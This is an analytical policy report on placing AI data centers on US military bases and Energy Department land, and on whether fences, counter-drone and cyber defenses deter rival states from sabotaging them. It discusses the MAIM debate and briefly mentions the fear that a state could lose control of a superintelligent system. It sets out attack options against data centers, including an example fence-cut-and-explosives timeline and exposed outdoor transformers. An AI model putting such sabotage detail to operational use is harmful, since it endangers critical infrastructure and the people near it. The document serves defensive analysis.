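# Military bases, air defense and cyber protection as deterrence against attacks on AI data centers

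## What federal siting offers and what deterrence by denial means

Since 2025 the United States government has been offering private companies land on military bases and Energy Department property for AI data centers. The companies finance, build and operate the centers, and the government remains the landlord. Military bases already have guarded fences, and some have counter-drone equipment. A data center there might therefore be harder to attack than one in an ordinary industrial park, and a rival state might decide that an attack was not worth the trouble. This deterrence argument needs some care, because the land programs are at an early stage and officials have mostly defended them on other grounds.

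### What an AI data center contains

From the outside, an AI data center looks like a group of very large warehouses. Inside, long rows of racks hold the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out the huge numbers of parallel calculations AI models need. Switches and fiber-optic cables connect the GPUs so that many thousands can work on one job. Electricity arrives through a substation, where transformers lower its voltage, and passes through breakers and batteries before reaching the racks. Pumps, pipes and chillers carry the heat away. Other computers, called facility control systems, run the power, cooling, fire protection and doors. "Compute" here means the chips together with the power, cooling and networks that run them.

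These sites differ from older data centers in scale. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, write that a conventional data center needs twenty megawatts or more, enough to supply fifteen to twenty thousand American homes. A rack of GPUs can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with five to fifteen for a rack of ordinary processors, and a training cluster can hold more than 100,000 GPUs. Developers now plan campuses of several gigawatts, including an eleven-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt site that would cover thirteen thousand acres of Montana.

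Nobody can hide or move such a data center. Vogt and Kollars add that an attacker need not reach the building, since the center depends on local power, water and data lines, and that one successful attack harms every organization that relies on the site. The cost is also concentrated. The investment firm Brookfield plans a $100 billion campus at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. A company spokesperson put construction and power at 30% of the total, WTOP News (2026) reported in *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data center*. The other $70 billion or so would go on servers, routers and chips. For a 1.8-gigawatt campus, that is nearly $40 billion of equipment per gigawatt, all of it indoors and most of it delicate.

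How long an attack would stop the work depends on which part it damages. Crews can often make up for lost outside power within hours. Data centers typically keep batteries and industrial-scale generators for outages, and if these cover only part of the load, a training run can stop and later resume from its last saved copy. A cut fiber line, or a forced shutdown that leaves the machinery intact, would probably also stop work for hours. Wrecked pumps, chillers or breakers would more likely stop it for weeks, if spares exist and the damage stays local.

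To stop a data center for a year, an attack would have to damage something that is built to order or in short supply across the industry. Large high-voltage transformers are the usual example, because American buyers have lately waited two years or more for new ones. A fire through the computer halls would be another, since the owner would have to rebuild and buy new chips in a tight market. All these durations are rough estimates based on how long the parts take to replace. Attackers have hit few data centers so far, and none on American soil that resembles the campuses now planned.

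### Denial, punishment and limited attack

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence in a 1959 paper, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, and developed the idea in his 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*. He defined deterrence as discouraging an enemy from military action by making him expect losses and risks greater than his gains. Denial mainly lowers the enemy's estimate of his chance of getting what he wants, while punishment mainly raises his estimate of what he will suffer afterwards and may do little to stop him from getting it. Snyder's typical cases were conventional armies for denial and strategic nuclear weapons for punishment.

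Snyder's definitions concerned the seizure of territory, and they need a small adjustment here because a rival that attacks a data center wants delay or damage. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail or to achieve too little. For example, a rival might consider sending drones against a campus substation but drop the plan because it expects jammers to stop most of them and a spare transformer to restore power within days. Denial has then worked, and the spare transformer has contributed as much as the jammers. Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an attack by threatening damaging retaliation. If Washington threatened to answer the same drone attack with strikes or sanctions, the substation would be as easy to destroy as before, and the rival would hold back only if it believed the threat.

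Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment overlap in practice. A defense that forces the attacker to use up expensive missiles also punishes the attacker a little, as Snyder recognized about armies. But retaliation requires attribution, which means the victim must establish who carried out the attack with enough confidence to respond. A fence or a jammer works equally well against an attacker whom nobody ever identifies.

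A limited attack is one meant to delay or damage a data center without starting a general war. The attacker could send a few drones against a transformer, plant malicious code in the cooling controls, or tamper with a component so that it fails months after installation. "Limited" describes the attacker's aim, so the damage might still run to billions of dollars, and the victim might not accept that the attack was limited.

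Espionage is a separate problem. A spy who wants to copy a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) usually wants the data center to keep running and the theft to go unnoticed. Some of the same guards and network controls help against both spies and saboteurs, but jammers and spare electrical transformers do not stop someone from copying the weights.

General war is at the other extreme. A state that has already decided on large-scale strikes against the United States has accepted the retaliation that would follow, and a data center would be one target among hundreds. Vogt and Kollars think that location inside the United States or China gives a center some protection against all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Location therefore already provides some deterrence, and base defenses might add to it mostly against attacks short of general war. The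 distinction is not always clear. Iran's 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf, for instance, came during an open war with the United States and Israel but hit third countries.

### The federal siting programs in December 2026

In Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, signed on July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered faster permits for large data center projects and told agencies to find federal land for them. The Energy Department had already listed 16 candidate sites that April. The military departments lease base land to private developers under an older law, section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code, in return for money, services or power. They call this arrangement an enhanced use lease.

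The day after the order, the Department of Energy chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and Savannah River in South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). Applications for Idaho closed in November 2025, and a selection was expected on December 19 (Mondaq, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). For Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration picked the engineering contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate over a one-gigawatt center, but said this was not a final lease award (*NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project*, 2026). For Paducah, the Department of Energy selected Brookfield to run the campus and NextEra Energy to build its power supply, with completion expected in 2031 (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand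 Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had received proposals for Oak Ridge but was turning them down for now.

The largest project is planned for a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio, where the legal position is less clear. In March 2026, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (Department of Energy, 2026) presented a plan by SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank, for a ten-gigawatt data center. By April, *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (Department of Energy, 2026) described the location as leased land. But in August a department spokesman told Pounds that the department would focus on completing and signing the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah.

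OpenAI signed a private lease in August to rent the Portsmouth campus from SB Energy for 20 years, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. The article places the campus only partly on the former enrichment site, while SB Energy's notice to federal permitting officials places the data center complex next to the department's site. Any protection that comes with federal land may therefore not cover all of the biggest campus in the program.

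The Air Force was the first military service to offer land for AI data centers, starting in October 2025 with sites at five bases for projects of at least 100 megawatts. According to its guidance to bidders, *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, the centers would mainly serve commercial customers. In April 2026 the Air Force added three Alaskan installations, with about 4,700 acres in 12 parcels (Jamison, 2026, *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska*).

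The Army has gone furthest toward construction. In March 2026 it conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* gives fiscal year 2027 for first operations at Fort Bliss and 2029 for Dugway, but calls the deal "not yet final." In August the Chinese financial journalist 李佳 wrote in *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power") that each investment was about $2 billion and that most of the other base projects were still out for bids or under assessment, without contracts. At Paducah's cost per gigawatt, $2 billion would buy less than 40 megawatts, so the figure may cover only a first phase or the buildings without their chips.

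On November 19, 2026, the Army issued a new request covering nine installations, with proposals due by January 18, 2027. In a change of priorities, bidders may now offer a power plant with or without a data center, but the Army will discard offers of a data center alone, as Cook (2026) reported in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. The law firm Holland & Knight adds in *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) that the Army will not commit to buying any of the power or computing capacity. The list includes Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, which Nieberg (2026), in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*, had found in Army contracting documents in April.

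The table sorts the sites by the stage each has reached, according to the latest public accounts. Those accounts report no signed federal lease at any site, except possibly Portsmouth.

| Stage | Sites | Latest account |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of the federal lease conflict | Portsmouth | Department of Energy, April 2026; Pounds, August 2026 |
| Developer selected, federal lease not reported as signed | Fort Bliss, Dugway, Savannah River, Paducah | 李佳, August 2026 (Army); National Nuclear Security Administration, July 2026; Pounds, August 2026 (Paducah) |
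| Proposals invited by the Army | Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Pine Bluff Arsenal, and the Blue Grass, Sierra and Tooele depots | Holland & Knight, December 2026 |
| Proposals invited by the Air Force | Arnold, Edwards, Davis-Monthan, Robins, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst; in Alaska, Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson and Clear | U.S. Air Force, 2025; Jamison, April 2026 |
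| Applications invited by the Energy Department | Idaho National Laboratory | Mondaq, 2025 |
| Proposals turned down for now | Oak Ridge | Pounds, August 2026 |

In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee added language to its fiscal 2027 defense spending bill that would require scrutiny of proposed data centers on military installations, then approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Committee approval does not make the bill law, and the added language would not halt the projects.

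### Why the government says it is doing this

The Department of Energy's reasons are mostly about electricity and speed. When it chose its first four sites, it cited lower energy costs, grid reliability, national security and American leadership in AI. For Paducah, it pointed to jobs and to existing transmission lines, water, fiber and land. The Air Force expects money or services in return for its land, and wants the right of first refusal on a developer's dedicated power supply during a grid outage. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called AI "a strategic asset for the Army" and the data centers a critical resource for it.

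Officials often mention "national security" in these statements, but they link it to competition with China, military use of AI and dependable power for the bases. They don't cite protecting the data centers from attack as a reason. The Army's November request comes closest, since its first preference for any data center is a hardened, physically isolated campus fit for Top Secret work. The building standard it cites, Intelligence Community Directive 705, exists chiefly to protect classified information from espionage, although thick walls and isolation would presumably hinder a saboteur as well.

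Outside commentators made the argument about protection from attack. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged the Energy Department in May 2025 to put security first in choosing sites because data centers would become prime targets for theft and sabotage. CNAS (2025) saw federal land as a unique opportunity to strengthen their security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* also lists stronger security among the benefits. A law firm's analysis of the November request, in the National Law Review, names "enhanced physical security" and lighter exposure to local land-use rules as possible attractions for developers.

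However, that analysis also reports that the 2025 offers had mixed results, partly because developers were wary of a base's security requirements when comparable private land was available. A guarded gate delays every electrician and truck, every day. The U.S. Air Force has promised to try to move the fence so that data center workers can enter without passing through base security, which would put the center just outside the guarded area. It is also not settled who would defend such a site. *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*, a 2026 comparison of candidate sites by the research institute RAND, found that energy is the binding constraint on most of them and recommended that the government write formal guidelines on, among other things, which party is responsible for security.

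## How defenses change a rival's decision to attack

A rival state that is considering a limited attack on a data center has to set what it might gain against what it might pay. Snyder defined deterrence in roughly these terms, and the comparison fits on one line. The rival attacks if

pB > C + qR

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is the benefit to the rival if it does, C is the cost of the operation, q is the chance of attribution, and R is the cost of the retaliation that would follow. The benefit might be a month's delay to an American training run. The cost of the operation covers the drones or the malicious code, but also the years it can take to place an agent. The left side is what the rival gains on average by trying, and the right side is what it pays on average.

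R is the rival's guess about what Washington would do after tracing the attack, so R is small if the rival expects only a protest, however strong the American armed forces are. The rival risks retaliation even if the attack fails, because investigators can examine a drone that crashed short of the fence at least as easily as one that exploded.

Leaders also decide in other ways. A government may refuse any operation with a one-in-a-hundred chance of war, or order one out of anger. But the inequality is useful for sorting defenses, because a defense has to change at least one of the five terms to deter a rival that weighs gains and losses at all.

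### Which term each defense changes

| Defense | Main effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards and gates | Lower p for intruders on foot or in vehicles | Raise C |
| Counter-drone defense | Lowers p for small drones | Raises C; captured wreckage raises q |
| Air and missile defense | Lowers p for large drones and missiles | Raises C, since the rival must send more of them |
| Military cyber protection | Lowers p for cyberattacks | Better monitoring raises q |
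| Vetting of staff and inspection of parts | Lowers p for insiders and supply-chain sabotage | Raises q |
| Spare equipment and backup power | Lower B | Little effect on the other terms |
| Location on a military base | Raises R | May raise q, and may also raise B |

Any owner with enough money and legal authority can take most of these measures, such as building a fence or buying a spare transformer. Location on a base is different because it can change R. A drone attack on a data center in an industrial park damages a company's property, but the same attack inside a base is an attack on a US military installation and could kill service members nearby. A president would find the attack on the base harder to ignore and easier to answer with force. No law obliges the president to respond in either case, so the increase in R depends on how the rival expects the president to respond.

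That increase is also less certain than a map of the bases would suggest, because a rival might not see a data center as part of the base if the Air Force moves a fence to leave it outside the guarded area. Being on a base can also make a data center a more attractive target. If it runs military work, as the Army would like some of its campuses to do, a successful attack both delays a commercial competitor and disrupts the Army, which raises B.

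### A worked example

Suppose a rival is choosing among small drones, a cyberattack and an insider. The numbers below are invented, with B set at 100 to make the other values easy to compare. Each method's net value is pB − C − qR. The rival picks the method with the highest net value, or does nothing if all are negative.

| Method | p | C | q | R | pB | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no defense | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 25 |
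| Cyberattack, no added defense | 0.25 | 8 | 0.3 | 30 | 25 | 8 |
| Insider | 0.2 | 9 | 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Small drones against counter-drone defense | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| Cyberattack against cyber defense | 0.15 | 8 | 0.3 | 30 | 15 | −2 |

With no defenses, the rival sends drones, which succeed 60% of the time. The owner then installs jammers and interceptors, which cut the drones' chance of success to 20% and force the rival to spend twice as much. This lowers the net value of a drone attack to −20, so the rival turns to a cyberattack, which has a net value of 8. If the owner also improves its cyber defenses, the net value of a cyberattack falls to −2, and the rival is left with using an insider, which has a net value of 5.

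The move from one method to the next is substitution. It reduces what the owner gets for its money, but it does not cancel the gain. If the rival's benefit equals the owner's loss, expected damage is pB, which starts at 60, falls to 25 after the counter-drone defense and falls to 20 after the cyber defense. Without substitution, the counter-drone defense would have removed the whole 60. With substitution it removes 35, which is still more than half. (Whether real attackers switch methods this readily is an empirical question, and a later section takes it up.)

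The cyber defense looks like poor value by comparison. It lowers expected damage by only 5 because the rival can use an insider instead, which is nearly as good an option for the rival as the cyberattack was. A defense is most valuable when the rival's next-best method is much worse than the one the defense counters.

The counter-drone defense is also stronger than necessary in this example. When drones cost 10, the rival prefers the cyberattack if p for drones is below 0.48. Lowering p further, to 0.2, doesn't change the rival's choice unless the owner has also dealt with the cyberattack, so buying better jammers may bring no further benefit. Real owners would still want some margin because they cannot measure p this exactly.

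The same calculation applies to the military location. Suppose it raises R by half for every method. For undefended drones, R rises from 60 to 90 and the net value falls by 15, from 25 to 10. For the insider, R rises from 30 to 45, but the net value falls by just 3 because the rival expects to be identified only one time in five. The added risk of retaliation therefore mainly deters attacks that are likely to be traced, and it adds to any pressure from fences and jammers to act covertly.

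Defense does not always reduce expected damage. The rival picks the attack method with the best net value, so it may have chosen drones over a more destructive method because they were cheaper and safer for it. A strong defense against drones could then push it toward the more destructive method. This does not happen in the example above, because the cyberattack and the insider both have lower chances of success than the drones, but it does happen in the example below, where the stakes are higher.

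### Resistance and recovery

Denial can reduce the product pB by lowering either factor. Resistance lowers p, as when a guard stops an intruder or a jammer brings down a drone. Recovery lowers B, because the owner restores the site so quickly that the rival gains little from a successful attack. The spare transformer in the previous section is an example.

Unlike resistance, recovery works no matter how the attacker got in. Suppose the owner in the example buys no jammers or new cyber defenses, but keeps enough spare parts to cut the benefit of any successful attack from 100 to 40. The net value falls to −11 for drones and to −7 for both the cyberattack and the insider, so none of the three is worth trying. Any benefit B below about 58 would be enough. Switching methods would not help the rival, though it could still look for another data center with fewer spares.

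Researchers at RAND have recently emphasized recovery, though mostly for the whole American AI industry rather than for single sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (April 2026) propose deterring conflict over advanced AI partly by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (July 2026) argues that resilience should be a core element of national AI strategy. Spreading compute over several sites would also lower B for an attack on any one of them.

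The durations in the previous section show the limits of recovery. An owner can store pumps, breakers and perhaps a transformer, but is unlikely to store a second set of servers and chips, which make up most of a campus's cost. So recovery suits the power and cooling systems, while the computer halls need to withstand an attack. Recovery also works less well against a rival that can strike again cheaply, because the owner may have already used its spares. And if the rival mainly wants to humiliate the United States or frighten investors, a quick repair removes only part of what it gains from the attack.

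### What the rival has to know

Every term in the inequality is the rival's estimate. If the owner installs jammers in secret, the true p for drones may be 0.2 while the rival still believes it is 0.6. The jammers then protect the data center by stopping most of the drones, but they do not deter the rival from sending them.

Keeping a defense secret can even slightly reduce the expected damage from the first attack. In the example, a rival that does not know about the jammers launches a drone attack with an expected damage of 20, while one that knows about them switches to the cyberattack, with an expected damage of 25. But the advantage lasts for one attack at most, because the rival learns from the failure. Announcing the defense might also have prevented the attack and any political crisis that followed.

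Publicizing a defense can also help an attacker. A rival that learns which radio frequencies a jammer covers can buy drones that use other frequencies or fly without a radio link. If it knows how many interceptors a site holds, it can send more drones than that. A public list of protected sites also shows which sites are unprotected. Defenders usually compromise by announcing that a defense exists, and perhaps demonstrating it in an exercise, while keeping its ranges, numbers and blind spots secret. This works better for fences and guns than for cyber defenses, because a rival cannot see cyber defenses by satellite and may doubt that they exist.

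The announcement can also draw attention to the target. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that if the government designates AI assets as strategic, it may encourage an attack by signaling that they are valuable and vulnerable. In the terms used here, the announcement raises the rival's estimate of B. The effect is probably small for a ten-gigawatt campus, because the developers have already publicized its size and cost. It matters more for a modest data center whose military customers nobody had noticed.

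### Mutual assured AI malfunction

So far a low p has been good for the United States. But some writers on superintelligence (AI systems that vastly exceed human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks) think it could be dangerous if the largest AI projects became too hard to attack. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a framework called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, replied to the framework's critics that September with a colleague from the center.

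Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the only state with superintelligence might develop weapons its rivals could not match, or find a way around their nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of good behavior. They might also fear that the state would lose control of the system, which would threaten everybody. They would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it was finished. The clearest trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja give is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems take over all the research needed to build better AI systems.

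The threatened sabotage escalates from covert operations, such as quietly degrading a training run, to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes strikes on energy infrastructure as well as on compute, so a campus's power plant would be a target along with its computer halls. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss these steps with each other in advance and escalate gradually, so that each step conveys growing alarm and leaves time to negotiate.

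Despite its name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. That standoff relied on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a preemptive attack on a project before it is finished. The threat restrains a developer because a project that rivals will probably wreck is not worth racing to complete. MAIM therefore requires that p stay high and that each side remain able to damage the other's leading data centers.

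This is why the MAIM proposal aims to preserve mutual vulnerability. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against long-range ballistic missiles to two sites each, and later to one. A side with a working shield for its cities might have thought it could strike first and survive the reply, and the other side might have attacked early for fear of that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites the treaty as an example of the effort governments have put into keeping deterrence stable. By the same reasoning, a country that made its data centers safe from sabotage could race to superintelligence without fear of interruption, so its rivals would have a motive to act before the protection was complete.

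Hendrycks and Khoja advise only against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, but they do not list which measures would qualify. A few jammers against small drones presumably would not. A hardened, isolated campus like the one the Army prefers for Top Secret work comes closer, especially if a company trained its most advanced models there. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a rival hardened its project while refusing transparency and negotiation, other states would have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions.

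Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor an international halt to frontier AI development, write that security at the main AI projects would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let governments watch and sabotage one another. They ask whether states might prohibit data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Guards and encryption could conceivably meet both conditions, because governments have more resources than criminals. It is hard to see how defenses against small drones could, since a jammer that stops a terrorist's quadcopter also stops the same model flown by a foreign agent.

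### Whether protecting compute weakens that restraint

If MAIM works, base defenses could undermine it, and the worked example can show how. Suppose the rival now fears for its survival, so B is 300 instead of 100. Suppose it can also launch a missile strike, with p at 0.9, C at 25, attribution certain and R at 180. These numbers are also invented. With B at 100, the strike would have had a net value of −115, so the rival would not have considered it.

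| Method, with B = 300 | Net value without defenses | Net value with counter-drone and cyber defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | 145 | 20 |
| Cyberattack | 58 | 28 |
| Insider | 45 | 45 |
| Missile strike | 65 | 65 |

The rival still prefers drones if the data center is undefended, but it prefers a missile strike if the owner defends well against limited attacks. The owner's chance of losing the data center then rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the missile strike could start a war.

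Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They expect security at leading AI projects to rise, partly because developers may use many AI systems to find and fix bugs in their own software, and partly because better surveillance would expose covert sabotage. If cyberattacks and sabotage both stopped working, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone, which they call dangerously unstable. A state might risk nuclear escalation by firing on a data center where it wrongly believed its rival was training the most advanced system.

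One reply is that covert options would remain. Fences, jammers and interceptors cannot stop a corrupted component or a bribed technician, and the insider option has the same net value in both columns of the table. Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI labs "remarkably lax" in 2025 and thought that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. On this view, a rival could still use the lower half of the ladder even if a base stopped every small drone.

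Cyberattacks and sabotage may not be strong enough to stop a rival's project, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that few cyberattacks have had very large effects, even in active conflicts that involved a state with leading cyber capabilities. A rival that needs to stop a project for a year gains little from a week's delay. Barnett and Scher also worry that repeated sabotage would use up the available methods as the defender learned from each attack. Putting a data center on a military base could exhaust those methods sooner if the base provided military cyber protection and vetted staff as well as physical defenses, because it would then block several kinds of attack at once.

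The other reply is that the threat behind MAIM was never very credible, so protecting compute gives up little. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, because superintelligence would probably arrive through many small steps with no obvious threshold. In the example, this would mean that an R of 180 for a missile strike on American soil is much too low. If the rival expects a large war in return, R might be in the thousands, and no reasonable B would make the strike worthwhile.

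Mazarr argues that MAIM has the logic of the Cold War backwards. In his account, the nuclear peace depended on each side having forces that would survive a first strike, so neither could carry out a successful one. By that logic, data centers that can survive an attack would make the situation calmer. He recommends hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening parts of the AI infrastructure, and adding redundancy. He also recommends that both countries promise not to preempt each other's AI progress.

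Hendrycks and Khoja respond to much of this criticism. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney had objected that retaliation and attribution would be less reliable than they are for nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat does not depend on attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage is deterred whoever carries it out. The reply is fair, since MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that red lines can be vague and still work, as with American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They think most of the dangers that critics describe, including poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, would come with any race to superintelligence.

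Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets also seems too strong. A rival could delay one project without destroying the whole American AI industry, and the industry is concentrating its compute in a few enormous campuses. His doubt about whether leaders would order a strike at all is harder to answer. Barnett and Scher's precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. The first two happened outside open war but used cyber methods against much weaker countries, and the third took place during a world war. These cases make covert sabotage between the United States and China plausible, but they provide very little evidence about whether either country would launch a missile strike.

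On balance, the objection is somewhat persuasive for a fully sealed project but much less so for ordinary base defenses. Counter-drone equipment removes one physical option but leaves the cyber and insider options that states have used in peacetime. The problem would arise if a campus were secret, hardened, closed to covert access and devoted to the most advanced training, and a rival believed that superintelligence was near. Even then, small changes to the numbers in the table could change the rival's choice. If air and missile defense cut the strike's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, the strike's net value would fall to 35 and the rival would choose the insider option again.

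The ABM Treaty also gives only limited support for leaving compute exposed. It bound both the United States and the Soviet Union, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite. It did not limit defenses against bombers or stop either country from guarding its missile silos. No comparable agreement covers data centers. If the United States unilaterally left its data centers vulnerable, China would have no obligation to do the same, and any state or group that wanted to delay an American company for ordinary commercial or political reasons would benefit.

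### A proposed national deterrence strategy

Gekker and colleagues consider deterrence by punishment in their July 2026 research agenda. They interviewed experts from AI companies, government and civil society and held a workshop where 14 participants scored possible priorities for AI security. A national AI deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, ahead of information sharing and technical protections for model weights. It was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities, a ranking that also accounted for how difficult each one would be. The panel was small, and several of the researchers work for AI security companies, although their disclosure does not link the deterrence strategy to those businesses.

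The gap that Gekker and colleagues describe concerns R. Private companies own most of the important AI assets, and the US government has not clearly committed to protecting them or said clearly what would follow an attack, so a rival may reasonably conclude that the risk of sabotage is acceptable. Gekker and colleagues want the government to decide in advance how it would respond to the theft of model weights or an attack on AI infrastructure, for example with economic sanctions or diplomatic measures. A detailed, mostly classified document would guide officials, and a short, deliberately less specific public statement would influence rivals.

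Such a policy could deter attacks that a base does not. In the worked example with B at 100, the counter-drone defense left the rival to choose between a cyberattack and an insider, each with an R of 30. If the rival came to expect the same retaliation for covert sabotage as for drones, R would rise to 60 and both methods would have a net value of −1. No attack would then be worthwhile, and the owner would not need better cyber defenses. The policy could also cover a data center in an industrial park as easily as one at Fort Bliss.

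Those margins are very thin, though, and they depend on attribution. Gekker and colleagues say the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it in public. A president who knows the culprit but cannot show the evidence may hesitate to impose sanctions, and a rival that expects this hesitation will set qR lower than American intelligence would justify. The agenda therefore calls for a strategy for how the US government would act when the accused state denies responsibility.

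The work would fall to several departments, including State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense, along with the intelligence agencies. Outside researchers could prepare principles for graduated responses and survey the existing legal powers, but Gekker and colleagues think only senior officials could put the policy into effect. They found that no government office is currently responsible for this work.

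## Guarded perimeters and the utilities that cross them

The simplest limited attack on a data center needs only a few people on foot with bolt cutters, rifles or explosives. A military base has fences, gates and guards to keep them out. How much these lower p, the chance that the attack succeeds, depends on who guards the leased land and how much of the data center's equipment lies outside the fence.

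### A ground attack, step by step

Security engineers often use a method that Sandia National Laboratories developed for nuclear sites. They compare how long guards take to arrive after the first alarm with how long the attackers still need to finish. The guards can interrupt the attack only if they arrive before then. Suppose intruders need one minute to cut a fence, two minutes to run to the transformers and one minute to place explosives. A sensor that detects the first cut gives the guards about four minutes. Without a sensor or a watchful patrol, the first alarm may be the explosion, and even a large guard force will arrive too late.

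Attackers usually study a site before they approach it, and distance makes this harder. Fort Bliss covers more than a million acres, so a data center deep inside it would be difficult to observe from public land. But several of the parcels on offer are near the edge of a base. Nieberg found in the Army's documents that one parcel at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses, and some at Fort Bragg are within half a mile of civilian housing. At Edwards in California, the U.S. Air Force is offering land "around the inside perimeter." Most people could not reliably hit a transformer with a rifle from half a mile away, but they could watch the site from a parked car or fly a small drone over the fence.

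Federal trespass law helps a little at this stage. Section 1382 of Title 18 of the US Code allows up to six months in jail for entering a military installation for an unlawful purpose, or for returning after an officer has ordered the person to stay away. The law may still apply if the Air Force moves a fence. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld its use against a protester on a public road outside the fence of Vandenberg Air Force Base, because the road was on land under the base commander's authority. Six months in jail would do little to deter a foreign agent. The law is more useful for letting guards detain and identify someone scouting a site before any damage occurs.

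Guards check identity documents at base gates, but unauthorized people sometimes get in. In February 2021 a man got through the main gate of Joint Base Andrews, near Washington, and boarded an aircraft from the fleet that carries senior officials. The Air Force inspector general blamed a guard's error at the main gate, a malfunctioning gate in the flight-line fence, and staff who did not challenge the man. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Chinese citizens had entered bases and other sensitive sites in the United States as many as 100 times in recent years. Some may have been spies and others lost, and some said they were following an online map to a fast-food restaurant on the base.

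Once inside a base, an intruder can reach many buildings without meeting a second fence. A well-guarded private campus may be better at stopping intruders. Google, for example, describes six layers of security at its data centers, including a fence with sensors, identity checks at the building and tighter checks at the computer halls. The inner layers mostly protect the chips and the data. Transformers, backup generators and many chillers stand outdoors, so a saboteur can damage them without entering the building.

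Armed guards matter most once intruders are near the equipment. Guards almost anywhere can shoot an armed attacker to defend themselves or other people. To protect property alone, Defense Department rules allow deadly force only for certain categories, such as assets vital to national security. A commercial tenant's transformers would not automatically qualify.

A rival state also has to get its saboteurs out, because capturing one makes attribution much easier, which raises q in the inequality from the previous section. A base commander can close the gates and search the grounds, while the owner of a private campus has to wait for local police. This may be one of the larger benefits of a base, but it disappears if the attackers don't have to enter it.

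The table compares typical arrangements, but individual sites differ a good deal. The nuclear-site column describes the areas that hold weapons material. A data center on other Energy Department land would not have the same fences or guards.

| Step | Military base | Energy Department nuclear site | Well-guarded private campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Commander can bar people from the land, but some parcels are near homes | Restricted land and patrols around the inner area | Public roads often run close by |
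| Entry | Identity checks at gates; sensors on only some fences | Several fences with sensors and cameras | Fence with sensors, vehicle barriers, identity checks |
| Reaching the equipment | Few further barriers outside restricted areas | Heavily armed guards and hardened buildings | Strong barriers around computer halls, weaker ones around outdoor equipment |
| Escape | Military police can close the gates | Guards can close the site; trespass in a fenced area carries up to a year in jail | Private guards depend on local police |

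### Who guards a leased parcel

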